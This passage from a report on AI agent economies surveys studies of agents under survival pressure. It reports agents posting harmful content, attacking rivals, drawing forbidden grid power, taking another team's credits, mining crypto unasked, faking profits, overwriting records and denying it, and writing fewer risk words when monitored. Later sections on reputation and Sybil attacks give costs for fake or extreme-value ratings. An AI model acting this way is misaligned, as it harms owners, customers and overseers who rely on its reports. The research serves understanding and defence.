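The ordinary prompt asked the model to grow its karma from 15,000 to 25,000. The survival prompt raised the target to 50,000, set an elimination threshold of 10,000, and described a losing streak that it attributed to cautious play. All ten models chose harmful memes more often under the survival prompt. The average rate rose from about 43% to 58%, an increase of 14.83 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.40 to 19.26). The smallest increase was 6.90 points, for Mistral Small, and the largest was 26.33,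 for Qwen3-235B. The 43% starting rate deserves as much attention as the increase, because the ordinary prompt contained no threat.

Sakib and colleagues varied the parts of the survival prompt separately to see which mattered, using three models and the same 33 events.

| Change to the prompt | Change in harmful choices (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to maximise karma aggressively | −2.0 | −12.2 to +8.2 |
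| Threatening language alone | −3.0 | −10.1 to +3.0 |
| Target raised to 50,000, no elimination | −1.0 | −10.2 to +8.2 |
| Elimination rule added, in calm language | +9.2 | +1.0 to +17.3 |
| Aggressive wording added to the elimination rule | +2.0 | −7.1 to +11.1 |

Only the elimination rule had a clear effect. The rule also stood out in an earlier, less tightly matched comparison on the same three models, but there it added 20 points, so the direction of its effect is better established than the size. The first row is relevant to agents that earn because someone told them to. A blunt order to earn as much as possible did not make these models more willing to post harmful material, although the interval is wide enough to hide a moderate effect in either direction.

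The designers gave harmful memes the highest karma value before moderation in 70% of events, to reflect the reach of provocative posts on real platforms. A harmless meme with value *b* earned 6*b* in the right community. A harmful meme with the same value also earned 6*b* if it stayed up, but it had a 30% chance of being removed, in which case it lost 4*b*. Its expected return was 0.7 × 6*b* − 0.3 × 4*b* = 3*b*, half that of the harmless meme. Even with harmful memes' higher values, the best humorous but harmless option had the better expected return in all 98 events tested.

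The prompt gave the models the 30% risk but neither the karma values nor the size of the penalty, so they had to guess whether harm was worth the risk, and they guessed wrong. They also didn't need to gamble to reach 50,000 karma, the target that the survival prompt described as out of reach for cautious players. Judging by the returns in the paper, seven of the ten models finished the ordinary condition with more than that.

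Sakib and colleagues also had three models advise a client under the same pressure instead of playing for themselves. Harmful choices rose by a further 9.1 points on average, mostly because of a 21-point jump for Gemini 3 Flash. Self-preservation cannot explain this rise, since the models had nothing of their own at stake. They seem to have been trying to meet the target for whoever was playing, which is closer to the reason in the second row of the table than the one in the third.

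Survival pressure also changed how the models explained their choices. Before choosing, each model wrote a short assessment of the event and the memes, and the researchers searched it for 30 words such as "offensive", "risky" and "harmful". In the ordinary condition, about 73% of the assessments that preceded harmful choices contained such a word, averaged across the ten models. Under the survival prompt the figure was 47%, and for GPT-5.1 it fell from 100% to 43%. Anyone monitoring the agents by reading their reasoning would therefore have seen fewer of these warning words when harmful choices were most common. However, the word search is a crude measure that agreed only moderately with a panel of model judges. In a separate field, where the models ticked whether they acknowledged a risk, they did acknowledge one more often under the survival prompt.

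### Survival without an instruction to survive

The MemeEconomy prompt told agents that they had to survive. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave their agents no such goal in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* They adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple creatures gather food on a grid, replacing the creatures with language models. The prompt described the world and the available actions. Moving used two units of energy, staying put used one, and an agent with no energy died. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

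In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per model, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six.

In another test, researchers told agents to fetch a treasure. When the path crossed lethal poison, GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100% to 33.3%. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time, so even models from the same period did not all avoid death.

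*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tested whether agents would take power that people depended on. Four copies of one model had to stay powered for 13 turns. They could draw on a shared battery or on a grid that the prompt said was forbidden and supplied hospitals and homes. Across 570 runs with 11 models, scarcity substantially increased use of the grid in nearly half the models. Others almost never used it. Some used it heavily, up to 36 times in one run, even when every agent started with enough power to last the game. Those agents were gathering power they did not need, so a threat to their survival cannot explain their behavior.

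Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the threat in an office setting in *Survive at All Costs*. A model managed a company's accounts and reported each year's result to the board. The model was told in its prompt that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal and that its work might not be fully monitored. Four models each went through five years of accounts five times. They reported every profitable year correctly. In the last of three loss-making years, they invented a profit in 14 of 20 runs, and in 9 of those runs they also overwrote the raw data. When questioned afterwards, three of the four models denied changing anything.

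This case study compares good years with bad ones. It does not compare the same losses with and without the threat of dismissal, so part of the effect could come from a general reluctance to report bad news. The case is worrying for an agent economy because the agent controlled the records others used to judge it. A selling agent that reports its own uptime or number of checks has similar control.

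### When thinking costs money

Most simulations let agents reason for free. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), every piece of text a model generates uses up the energy that keeps it active. The charge for a model call is

*C* = 0.015 × *T* × √*S*

where *T* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) and *S* is the model's size in billions of weights. A thousand tokens cost 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9. Agents earned energy by answering exam questions, at 200 units for an easy one and 800 for a hard one, and shared the reward if several answered the same question correctly. An agent with no energy stopped until another agent donated some.

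Hansen and colleagues ran five small models together for 30 rounds and repeated the experiment with five sets of questions. When the prompt told each agent to maximise its own energy, the three smallest models stayed active throughout every run. The largest lasted 5.2 rounds on average and earned only 0.38 units of energy for each unit it spent. When the researchers removed the surcharge for size, the larger models still used the most tokens, but none ran out of energy. Among these models, charging for computation favoured those that reasoned briefly.

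The researchers let agents sabotage a job by cancelling its reward, at a cost of 10 units, but only one model did so, four times in all. This is milder than the attacks in Sugarscape, even though the prompt named survival as the agents' primary motivation. The reason may be that a Sugarscape agent that killed its neighbour collected the neighbour's energy, while an agent that sabotaged a job had to pay and gained nothing directly.

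### Resource-gathering in realistic tasks

All of these experiments confronted the model with scarcity or a threat. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built seven tasks to measure how often agents would take forbidden shortcuts during ordinary office work. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team's cloud budget is about to run out, and the agent can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent can use scarce processors through an account it wasn't assigned. Other shortcuts involve tampering with shutdown controls. The agent had to find the files containing the rules and tools, and the prompt never suggested the shortcut.

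Across ten models, 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%) involved the shortcut. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The reported effects imply that the rules allowed the shortcut in about 18 of the 86 runs.

| Change to the task | Change in shortcut use (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Approved route blocked | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
| Rules made vague | +4.8 |
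| Success described as critical | 0.0 |
| Existential stakes added to critical ones | −0.5 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | −7.6 |

The last row is the most direct evidence that agents gather resources as a means to something else. With permission held constant, agents used the shortcut in about 8% of runs when it helped with the task and almost never when it didn't. In 74 of the 83 cases that the researchers confirmed from the logs, agents tried the approved route first. In one budget task where that route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

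This supports a modest version of Omohundro's argument. How useful a resource is for the task affects whether agents take it, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show that agents with many different goals converge on acquiring resources in general. The tasks are also short and involve no other agents, so they cannot show whether an agent in a market would build up savings over months.

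Part of the remedy may be easy to implement. In a follow-up on the three worst tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved route was blocked. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did adding an official way to report that the work was stuck. An importer could give its purchasing agent a similar way to report that its budget has run out, so that it has an alternative to finding more money.

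### How much comes from the prompt

The wording of a prompt alone can greatly change how agents behave. When Masumori and Ikegami described Sugarscape to the models as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate dropped from 83.3% to 16.7%. In the Energy Society, no agent in the basic setup donated anything when told to maximise its own energy. When the goal was to maximise the group's total energy, one model spent 29% of its actions on donations, mostly to revive larger models, and sometimes ran out of energy itself.

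Lu and colleagues' larger experiment is even more sensitive. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a model must either accept its own shutdown or do something harmful to prevent it, and tested 20 models. Each model had to write a "superficial" thought for users and an "inner" thought that nobody else would see, and make a choice in each. GPT-5-Chat made the harmful choice in 0.9% of its superficial thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. Asking for a secret second answer encourages the model to make the two differ, so the 92.7% is poor evidence of what it would do as an agent. Lu and colleagues also note that nobody has a reliable way to uncover a model's real thoughts.

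When the small model Qwen3-8B gave a single answer instead of two, it chose harm in 8.2% of cases. The rate rose to 46.4% after the researchers added a short passage stating that fulfilling the mission mattered most and that a model could not help anyone once shut down. The passage nearly restates the instrumental argument, so the model did not have to infer that survival was useful. Two other small models given the same passage reached only 9.9% and 14.1%.

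The two experiments that separated tone from circumstances gave more consistent results. Agents responded to a fact about their situation, either a rule that would eliminate them or a blocked route to finishing their work. Threatening language had no measurable effect in MemeEconomy, and existential framing had no effect in *Instrumental Choices*. The model learned of the elimination rule through its prompt, and an agent in a market would also have to read about such a rule somewhere. The relevant question for a real market is whether owners run agents under such a rule and tell them about it.

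### Agents that acquired resources or paid their own way

Some owners already run agents that stop when their money runs out. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, describes Automaton, an open-source agent template from the Conway project. The program checks its wallet regularly, cuts back when the balance is low and stops when it reaches zero. The platform build or die works similarly and lets agents sell services through x402. The platform's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* claims that many agents earn money there, but revenue alone does not show that an agent covers its costs.

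The best-documented trial suggests that agents struggle to cover their running costs. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks with no assigned task. Every model call drew on a budget, and an agent that exhausted it would stop. No agent earned enough to keep running beyond the starting balance of $600, so the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of essays that one agent had compiled.

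Masumori and colleagues attribute the agents' trouble supporting themselves to both the agents and their surroundings. Websites required phone numbers and blocked automated accounts, and models that solve assigned problems well were much worse at finding work that would support them. The agents' underlying software included an instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, which the researchers deleted in late April. Self-initiated activity rose steeply afterwards, although other changes happened around the same time. The team saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment, but people monitored the agents and could halt any of them, so this is limited reassurance about unmonitored agents.

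Other agents have earned more. Qu and colleagues cite one that published over 2,000 blog posts and took in about $200 in a week. They point out that few tests measure revenue and running costs together, which makes claims of self-sufficiency hard to check. Demand from other agents is still small. Hodge's permissive estimate is that AI agents spent about $1.9 million through x402 in sixteen months, or roughly $3,900 a day. If all of it went to agents that cost $15 a day to run, it would support about 260 of them, though sales to people could support more.

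The clearest report of an agent acquiring resources unasked comes from training, not from a market. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that an Alibaba-affiliated team found its experimental agent ROME had tried to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to. The agent diverted processors from its own training and opened a connection to an outside machine, and security alarms alerted the team. The researchers, quoted by Tom's Hardware, call such events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* also attributes them to training and cautions against seeing them as conscious decisions.

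ROME is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than the headlines suggest. The mining would count as a means to another goal only if the currency were useful in the agent's assigned task. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen actions that only coincided with a reward. In either case, the owner lost computing time.

Owners still have a reason to build agents that fund themselves, because they can take a share of the income. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which copies of an agent either pay into a wallet shared with the developer or keep their own wallets and give the developer part of any surplus. They expect these arrangements to appear before fully independent agents. A fully shared wallet also lets the developer stop the copies by withdrawing the money. An agent with its own wallet could keep paying for its servers after the developer lost interest.

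## When a reputation is worth keeping and when it pays to cash it in

An agent that sells services can earn money slowly by doing good work, or quickly by taking a customer's payment and delivering nothing. An agent that cheats loses future business. Economists have long studied when that loss is large enough to keep a seller honest, and the answer depends heavily on whether a cheat can come back under another name.

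### Why honesty has to earn a premium

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market without courts. Customers cannot judge quality before they buy, but they warn one another at once, so a firm that cheats anybody loses every future sale of high-quality goods. Losing those sales does not deter cheating if the price only just covers the cost of good work, because the firm would make no profit on them anyway, while cheating brings in one round of profit. Klein and Leffler concluded that firms keep their promises only if the price is far enough above cost that the profits on future sales outweigh the profit from cheating once.

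Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how large this premium must be. Let *p* be the price, *c* the cost of good work, *c*₀ the cost of the worst work the seller could pass off as good, and *r* the interest rate over one period. A seller that cheats once and leaves earns *p* − *c*₀. A seller that stays honest earns *p* − *c* every period, which is worth (*p* − *c*)(1 + *r*)/*r* today. The two are equal when

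*p* = *c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀)

Suppose a careful port survey costs an agent $40 to produce, a copied one costs $4, and interest is 1% per period. The price must then be at least $40.36 for careful work to be as profitable as copying. The premium over the $40 cost is only $0.36 because buyers catch a bad survey immediately. If they needed ten periods to notice, the premium would rise to about $3.77. If they noticed only one bad survey in ten, it would be $3.60.

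Newcomers pay for this premium in advance. Buyers have no reason to believe a new seller, so in Shapiro's model it must sell its first survey for $4, even if the work cost $40. If newcomers could charge more, anyone could enter, sell one copied survey at a profit and leave. A new seller that spends $40 on the work loses $36 on that first sale and recovers the money at 36 cents per period for as long as it stays in business. The published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), describes the premium as compensation for an investment in reputation.

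Klein and Leffler assumed in a footnote that a cheat cannot restart in the same industry under a new name. They also argued that spending on things a firm cannot resell, such as brand advertising, helps keep it honest, because it loses that investment if it cheats. An AI agent has less to lose, because its prompts, code and servers work just as well under a new name. It may lose nothing valuable except its record.

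### Why cheap names make newcomers suspect

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when a new name is free. In its model, strangers meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before, but not who is behind it. A fixed share of players leaves each period, and newcomers replace them.

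If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, and almost nobody cheats. But when new names are free, a player can cheat and return under another name as an apparent newcomer. In theory, everyone could deter this by refusing to cooperate ever again after a single offence, but then one malicious player or one accidental keystroke would end cooperation across the whole market.

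The more robust remedy is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by putting up with some cheating from established players. A player gains 1 point by cheating a cooperative partner, so the dues must take at least 1 point from anyone who starts again as a newcomer. If 10% of players leave each period and the population is large, established players have to cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. Each player loses about half a point of the ten that full cooperation would earn over a lifetime, so the market achieves about 95% of its potential.

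Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where occasional mistakes occur, no other stable arrangement does much better than imposing dues on newcomers. If an established name were worth no more than a new one, players would cheat and return under a new name. Since nobody can tell a returning cheat from a real newcomer, both must face the same dues. The market could waive the dues after any period in which nobody misbehaved, but in a large population somebody nearly always does, if only by accident.

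On eBay, the dues were lower prices for new sellers and slower delivery for new buyers. A new AI agent could offer discounts or accept only small jobs. By Friedman and Resnick's reasoning, discounts waste less, because the customer gains what the newcomer gives up, while nobody gains from a job the newcomer isn't allowed to do.

A registration fee can replace the dues, but it has to deter rich cheats without shutting out poor newcomers, and a single fee may do neither. Friedman and Resnick prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and certifies one pseudonym per person for each market. It signs the pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so it never learns which name belongs to whom. Participants can stay anonymous, but they can't get a second certified name in that market after cheating.

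Such a system for AI agents would have to restrict the people or companies behind the agents, since an owner can create agents at will. Little of the infrastructure for this exists. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents have no equivalent of the legal registration that credit-rating agencies rely on for people.

### A model of an agent that can start again

Gatta and colleagues combine these ideas in a model of a single selling agent. In each period, the agent either works honestly or steals what it can and restarts from a worse position. Suppose a freight-booking agent receives customers' money, keeps a fee and passes the rest to shipping companies. The figures below are illustrative, and one period is a month.

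| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *F* | Reputation level: how good the agent's ratings are, from 0 to 1 | |
| *M* | Record depth: how much recent evidence supports the ratings, from 0 to 1 | |
| *v*(*F*, *M*) | Money that customers entrust to the agent each month | $10,000 |
| *f* | Fee, as a share of *v* | 0.05 |
| θ | Share of *v* that the agent could steal | 0.8 |
| κR | Cost of re-entering the market after cheating | $200 |
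| κS | Stake that a cheat forfeits, as a share of *v* | 0 at first |
| *a* | Monthly cost of locking up each dollar of stake | 0.02 |
| β | Discount factor: the value today of a dollar next month | 0.99 |

The model separates reputation level (*F*) from record depth (*M*) because a perfect score from three customers attracts less business than the same score from three thousand. *v* rises with both, and an increase in either raises it more when the other is high. Good work raises *F* gradually, and *M* grows as the agent handles more business.

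An honest agent earns its fee, minus the cost of keeping its stake locked up:

*fv* − *a*κS*v*

A cheating agent takes the stealable share, forfeits the stake and pays to re-enter:

(θ − κS)*v* − κR

Subtracting the first from the second gives the one-period gain from cheating:

[θ − *f* − κS(1 − *a*)]*v* − κR

Without a stake, the freight agent can steal $8,000 and spend $200 on re-entry, leaving $7,800. An honest month brings in $500, so the agent gains $7,300 by cheating. This figure slightly understates the temptation because it leaves out the cost of doing good work, which a cheat saves.

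Whether the theft pays depends on how long the agent goes without business afterward. The theft gains it $7,800. Discounted at 1% a month, 17 months of lost fees, counting the month of the theft, are worth about $7,850 today, so cheating pays if the agent can restore its old volume of business in 16 months or less. If it never could, it would give up an honest income worth $50,000 for that $7,800.

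### How a better reputation can increase temptation

A better reputation brings an agent more business, which gives it more future income to protect but also more customer money it could steal. Gatta and colleagues' central result is that the second effect can outweigh the first, so a good record doesn't always make an agent safer.

The table below shows both effects for the freight agent, without a stake and on the assumption that a cheat never gets business again.

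| Monthly volume | Net gain from theft | Value of honest fees, β = 0.99 | Value of honest fees, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $200 | $2,500 | $250 |
| $2,000 | $1,400 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| $10,000 | $7,800 | $50,000 | $5,000 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, honesty is more profitable than cheating at every volume, and its advantage grows with reputation. With 0.9, the agent is honest until its monthly volume passes about $667, when cheating becomes more profitable. Customers who chose this agent for its long record would be choosing it when it had the most reason to cheat them.

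For an agent without a stake whose reputation changes very slowly, temptation rises with reputation when

θ > *f*/(1 − β)

The right-hand side is the value of all future fees on one dollar of monthly business. In the example, where the agent can steal 80 cents, that value is $5 when β is 0.99 and 50 cents when β is 0.9.

Gatta and colleagues relate β to how often customers arrive. An agent that sells daily loses income sooner than one that sells twice a year, so its β is closer to 1. In Friedman and Resnick's market, the probability of staying also acts like a discount factor, because a player earns nothing after it leaves. If the freight agent faced a 9% chance of shutdown each month, its effective discount factor would fall from 0.99 to about 0.9. A rule that shuts down agents with low earnings could therefore weaken an agent's incentive to protect its reputation just when it is short of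 money.

The inequality is exact only in the limit where reputation never changes. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, letting reputation change. When each new interaction had a weight of 0.001 in the agent's record, the results nearly matched the inequality's predictions. As the weight rose towards 0.2, the results differed more from those predictions, and a better reputation increased temptation for some agents and reduced it for others. The inequality is therefore most reliable for markets where ratings average over a long history.

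### Keeping a damaged name or starting afresh

After cheating, an agent might keep its old name with worse ratings or return under a new one. Gatta and colleagues model these cases separately. The theft lowers *F* but leaves *M* largely intact if the agent keeps its name, while both fall to a low starting value if it takes a new one.

In their numerical setup, an agent's volume as a share of its maximum is √(*FM*), and a new identity starts with *F* and *M* at 0.01. Suppose an agent has *F* = 0.9 and *M* = 0.8, and the latest period has a weight of 0.1 in its record. It handles 85% of the maximum volume. If it steals but keeps its name, *F* drops to 0.81, while *M* rises slightly because even a theft adds to the record. Its volume is then 81% of the maximum, compared with 1% under a new name.

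The old name is therefore worth keeping unless customers abandon it almost completely. They probably would if the agent robbed every customer in a month, but an agent that cheats a few customers and hides the complaints in a high average could plausibly keep some of its business. Gatta and colleagues proved that, with the value of future business held fixed, cheating is more attractive when more of the agent's reputation survives. Their numerical results generally agree. Across the discount factors and staking costs they tried, forcing a cheat to start again usually left fewer situations in which cheating was the best choice.

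Easy access to new names can still weaken the incentive to be honest. The market benefits when a cheat loses its good record, but on an open network the cheat's owner can also drop a bad record by starting again under a new name. The owner can choose whichever name leaves it with more business, so the penalty for cheating is the smaller of the loss from keeping the old name and the loss from starting over. If buyers readily trust newcomers, a new name keeps the penalty small no matter how harshly they treat the old one.

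The owner may also be able to sell the name, as ERC-8004 allows. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which being able to sell a name privately gives its owner a reason to protect it until the end. But the buyer may want a good record only to exploit it, and can pay for one instead of doing the years of honest work that a cheat would need in the model.

If ratings ignore the size of a job, sellers can also shorten those years by building a reputation on small sales, then exploit it on large ones. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), which simulates sellers that can exit and re-enter, lists this tactic among the weaknesses of reputation systems. At the earlier assumed production cost of 0.4 cents per report, a thousand honest one-cent tariff reports would cost their seller $4. If that record qualified the seller to handle $10,000 of freight payments,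 the prospect of losing it would hardly deter the seller from taking the money. Gatta and colleagues count only economically meaningful business toward record depth, which rules out this shortcut in their model but not in a real registry.

### What a stake costs honest agents

A stake makes cheating expensive even if the agent can change its name the same day. Setting the one-period gain to zero gives the stake that removes it:

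κS = (θ − *f* − κR/*v*)/(1 − *a*)

The freight agent would have to lock up (0.8 − 0.05 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 74.5%, of its volume, which is $7,449. With that stake, it would be indifferent between stealing and staying honest. A theft would leave it with $351 after the lost stake and the cost of re-entry. An honest month would also bring in $351, because tying up the stake costs $149 of the $500 fee, or about 30%.

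The agent can post less if cheating also loses it future business. The following figures assume that after cheating it gets no business for a while and then recovers its full volume.

| Months without fees, counting the month of the theft | Stake that removes the gain | Honest income left each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7,449 | $351 |
| 5 | $5,931 | $381 |
| 10 | $3,733 | $425 |
| 15 | $1,115 | $478 |
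| 17 or more | None | $500 |

A market that makes names harder to replace can thus charge honest sellers less. The one-period formula ignores this effect and may greatly overstate the stake a market needs. With one set of parameters that Gatta and colleagues used (θ = 0.7, *f* = 0.06, β = 0.9 and *a* = 0.03), it gives a stake of 61% of the largest possible volume, while their formula for slowly changing reputations implies that about 8% would be enough.

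The cost of holding a stake can also reduce honesty's advantage over cheating. At $149 a month, the freight agent's stake costs an honest agent $14,898 in today's money if it stays in business forever, twice what a cheat would forfeit. If a cheat could never return, the stake would reduce honesty's advantage from $42,200 to $34,751. This happens when *a* is greater than 1 − β, meaning that holding a dollar of stake for a month costs the agent more than waiting a month to receive a dollar. In the limiting case of their model, Gatta and colleagues show that a higher stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat, even when it reduces honesty's advantage. That result depends on their assumption that *a* is less than *f*, which keeps honest work profitable. If the freight agent's fee were 1% instead of 5%, any stake above half its volume would cost more to hold than the agent earned.

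Stakes may lower quality too. Gatta and colleagues found that for agents that never cheat, a higher stake reduces their effort or leaves it unchanged. Effort attracts more business, but each extra dollar of business is worth less if the agent has to lock up more money to handle it. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. A market could also reduce the cost of staking by paying interest on stakes or accepting assets that have few other uses.

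### Chance, mistakes and agents that do not maximise

The model assumes that good work always improves the agent's ratings by the expected amount, and that the market always catches a theft and takes the full stake. Neither assumption holds in real markets. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing agent economies, calculates that deterring a $100,000 theft takes a stake of $376,259 when the chance of detection is 80.5% and a cheat loses only a third of its stake. Honest agents get the stake back, but *AgentCity* concedes that only operators with cheap or idle capital could sensibly take such jobs.

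The same rates would make staking unworkable for the freight agent. The expected loss would be about 27 cents per dollar staked, so the stake would have to be roughly $29,700 to remove the one-period gain. Holding that much would cost an honest agent $594 a month, more than its $500 fee, so both honest and dishonest agents would do better to stay out of the market.

Honest agents also suffer from false accusations. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, consider a platform that sees only customers' complaints, some of which are mistaken. If every complaint lowers a seller's reputation and time slowly restores it, an honest seller's score settles below perfect. For example, the score settles at 0.75 out of 1 if 5% of satisfied customers complain, each period's penalty is half the complaint rate, and the seller recovers a tenth of its lost reputation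 per period. False accusations can also make stakes less effective. A 1% monthly chance of wrongly losing $7,449 would cost the honest freight agent another $74 a month on average. Its income would fall to $277, below the $351 it could get by stealing, so a stake that was just large enough to deter theft would no longer do so.

Yang and colleagues also assume that customers check trusted sellers less carefully, so a lie by a highly rated seller draws fewer complaints. If so, a good reputation would give the freight agent more money to steal and a better chance of getting away with it. They built this assumption into their market and did not measure it, but it strengthens the case for larger penalties for highly rated sellers.

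The model also assumes that a single decision-maker, the agent or its owner, always chooses the most profitable course. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested the choices language models make in a market where four GPT-5.1 sellers diagnosed and treated the problems of four GPT-5.1 buyers over 16 rounds. Sellers could give a cheap treatment that would not work, give an expensive one that the buyer did not need, or charge for more than they delivered. In some runs, buyers could recognise sellers that had treated them before.

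Recognition often reduced ineffective treatment and overcharging slightly, but it increased unnecessary treatment and had no consistent effect on overall welfare. This is only weak evidence against the theory, which predicts no effect when everyone knows which round is last, as they did here. A seller has no future business to protect in the last round, so buyers should expect cheating then whatever the seller did before. That removes the reason to behave well in the round before it, and so on back to the first. However, people in a comparable experiment responded to reputation more reliably than the models did.

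The sellers' instructions mattered much more than their reputations. Sellers told to value the market's efficiency rarely defrauded anyone, while those told to pursue their own interest, or given no objective, kept cheating throughout. Erlei and Meub also found that buyers looked at price levels and ignored whether the prices gave a seller a reason to cheat. Such buyers would not insist on paying the price premium that makes honesty worthwhile in Klein and Leffler's market, and might well avoid sellers that charged it.

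The assumption of profit-seeking is more plausible for owners. An owner can calculate when stealing from customers who trust the agent's record would earn more than continuing to collect fees, and can then rewrite the agent's instructions or empty its wallet. Using a model that never considers cheating would not prevent this, because customers trust a name that the owner controls.

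## Fake identities and manufactured ratings

An owner who can replace one seller's name can also run many names at once, making a single business look like several competing sellers or many satisfied customers. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term in a study of networks that keep copies of a file on several strangers' computers. The copies protect the file only if the computers belong to different people. Ratings have the same weakness, because ten good ratings are better evidence than one only if ten different customers wrote them.

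### Why a network cannot count strangers

A computer that knows other participants only through their messages has no direct way to tell how many people are behind the names. One solution is an authority that certifies a single name per person. Without one, Douceur argued, two names can prove that they belong to different owners only by doing something that one owner could not do alone. For example, a network could set every name a puzzle that takes a fixed amount of computing and admit only those that solve it in time. Douceur proved that such tests have severe limits, which some invented numbers illustrate:

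- An owner with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve the puzzle for 50 names.
- If the network tests names one after another, the owner can reuse the same computer and add names without limit.
- If any five members can vouch for a newcomer, an owner with five accepted names can vouch for as many more as it likes.
- If 1,000 honest members test newcomers at different times and five vouchers are enough, an owner with the weakest computer can still get 200 names accepted, by satisfying a different group of five each time.

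Preventing a Sybil attack would require everyone to have nearly equal resources and all identities to be tested at the same time, which Douceur considered unrealistic for a large network. A blockchain fee is a better obstacle than a puzzle in one respect, because money spent on one identity cannot be spent on another, but the fee still has to be large enough to deter attackers.

### What software agents make cheaper

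Douceur's paper opens with Judith Donath's remark that, some claim, people can have as many online personas as they have time and energy to create. That limit was real when a person had to write every persona's messages, but a language model removes most of it. Karten and colleagues simulated a used-car market in which one deceiver advertised the same kind of bad car under several names, in styles ranging from formal and technical to casual and brief.

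Software can also generate a transaction history for a fake identity. Xiong and colleagues found 80 reviewer wallets on Base that one operator had funded through the same contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. Before they started rating, 56 of them had made exactly eight transactions. At the median fee on Base, all 800 ratings would have cost about $2.16. This operator was detectable because the wallets followed identical routines, but varying the routines would take little extra work.

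Agents also make fakes harder to detect. Investigators of older markets looked for identical amounts, regular timing and groups of wallets with a common source of funds. Ling and colleagues point out that honest AI agents produce the same patterns. An agent that calls a metered service may pay the same amount at fixed intervals, and its wallet may share a source of funds with thousands of others.

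Tracing where the money ends up can help distinguish a genuine purchase from a self-payment, because only a self-payment returns the money to the buyer's control. Ratings leave no such trail, since a reviewer doesn't have to pay the seller, so investigators of fake ratings have to rely on weaker signs.

### The price of a rating and of a sale

An owner can inflate a seller's standing by rating it from other wallets or by buying from it. The cost of the first method depends on how buyers combine the ratings. Suppose they take a plain average and ignore values above 100. A seller with *n* ratings that average *m* can then reach a target τ with

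*k* = *n*(τ − *m*)/(100 − τ)

extra ratings of 100, rounded up. If the data company's agent has 40 ratings that average 80, it needs 40 fake ones to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues measured the median fee for submitting a rating at $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum, so the forty would cost about 11 cents on Base and $2.20 on Ethereum. Most agents have far fewer ratings to outweigh. Among ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one more top rating to pass 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

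The attack takes even fewer ratings if buyers average the numbers exactly as the registry stores them, because the registry accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction. A single rating of 490 would lift the data company's average from 80 to 90. A competitor could ruin a seller the same way. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Discarding values outside the normal range, as Quicknode's explorer does, prevents this but not the forty ratings of 100. Using the median instead of the mean would help more, since an attacker would need to supply about half of all the ratings to control the result.

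Xiong and colleagues compare these prices with what the rated agents earn. Among agents on Base whose x402 income they could identify, the median had received $0.70 in total, which is 259 times the cost of a rating. This ratio is weak evidence of an incentive to cheat, because few people would manipulate a market for 70 cents, and past income is a poor guide to what a cheat could take in future. *AgentValve* makes the stronger point that a buying agent that turns a public score directly into a decision to pay can lose any amount, because nothing in the registry limits how much money may depend on a score.

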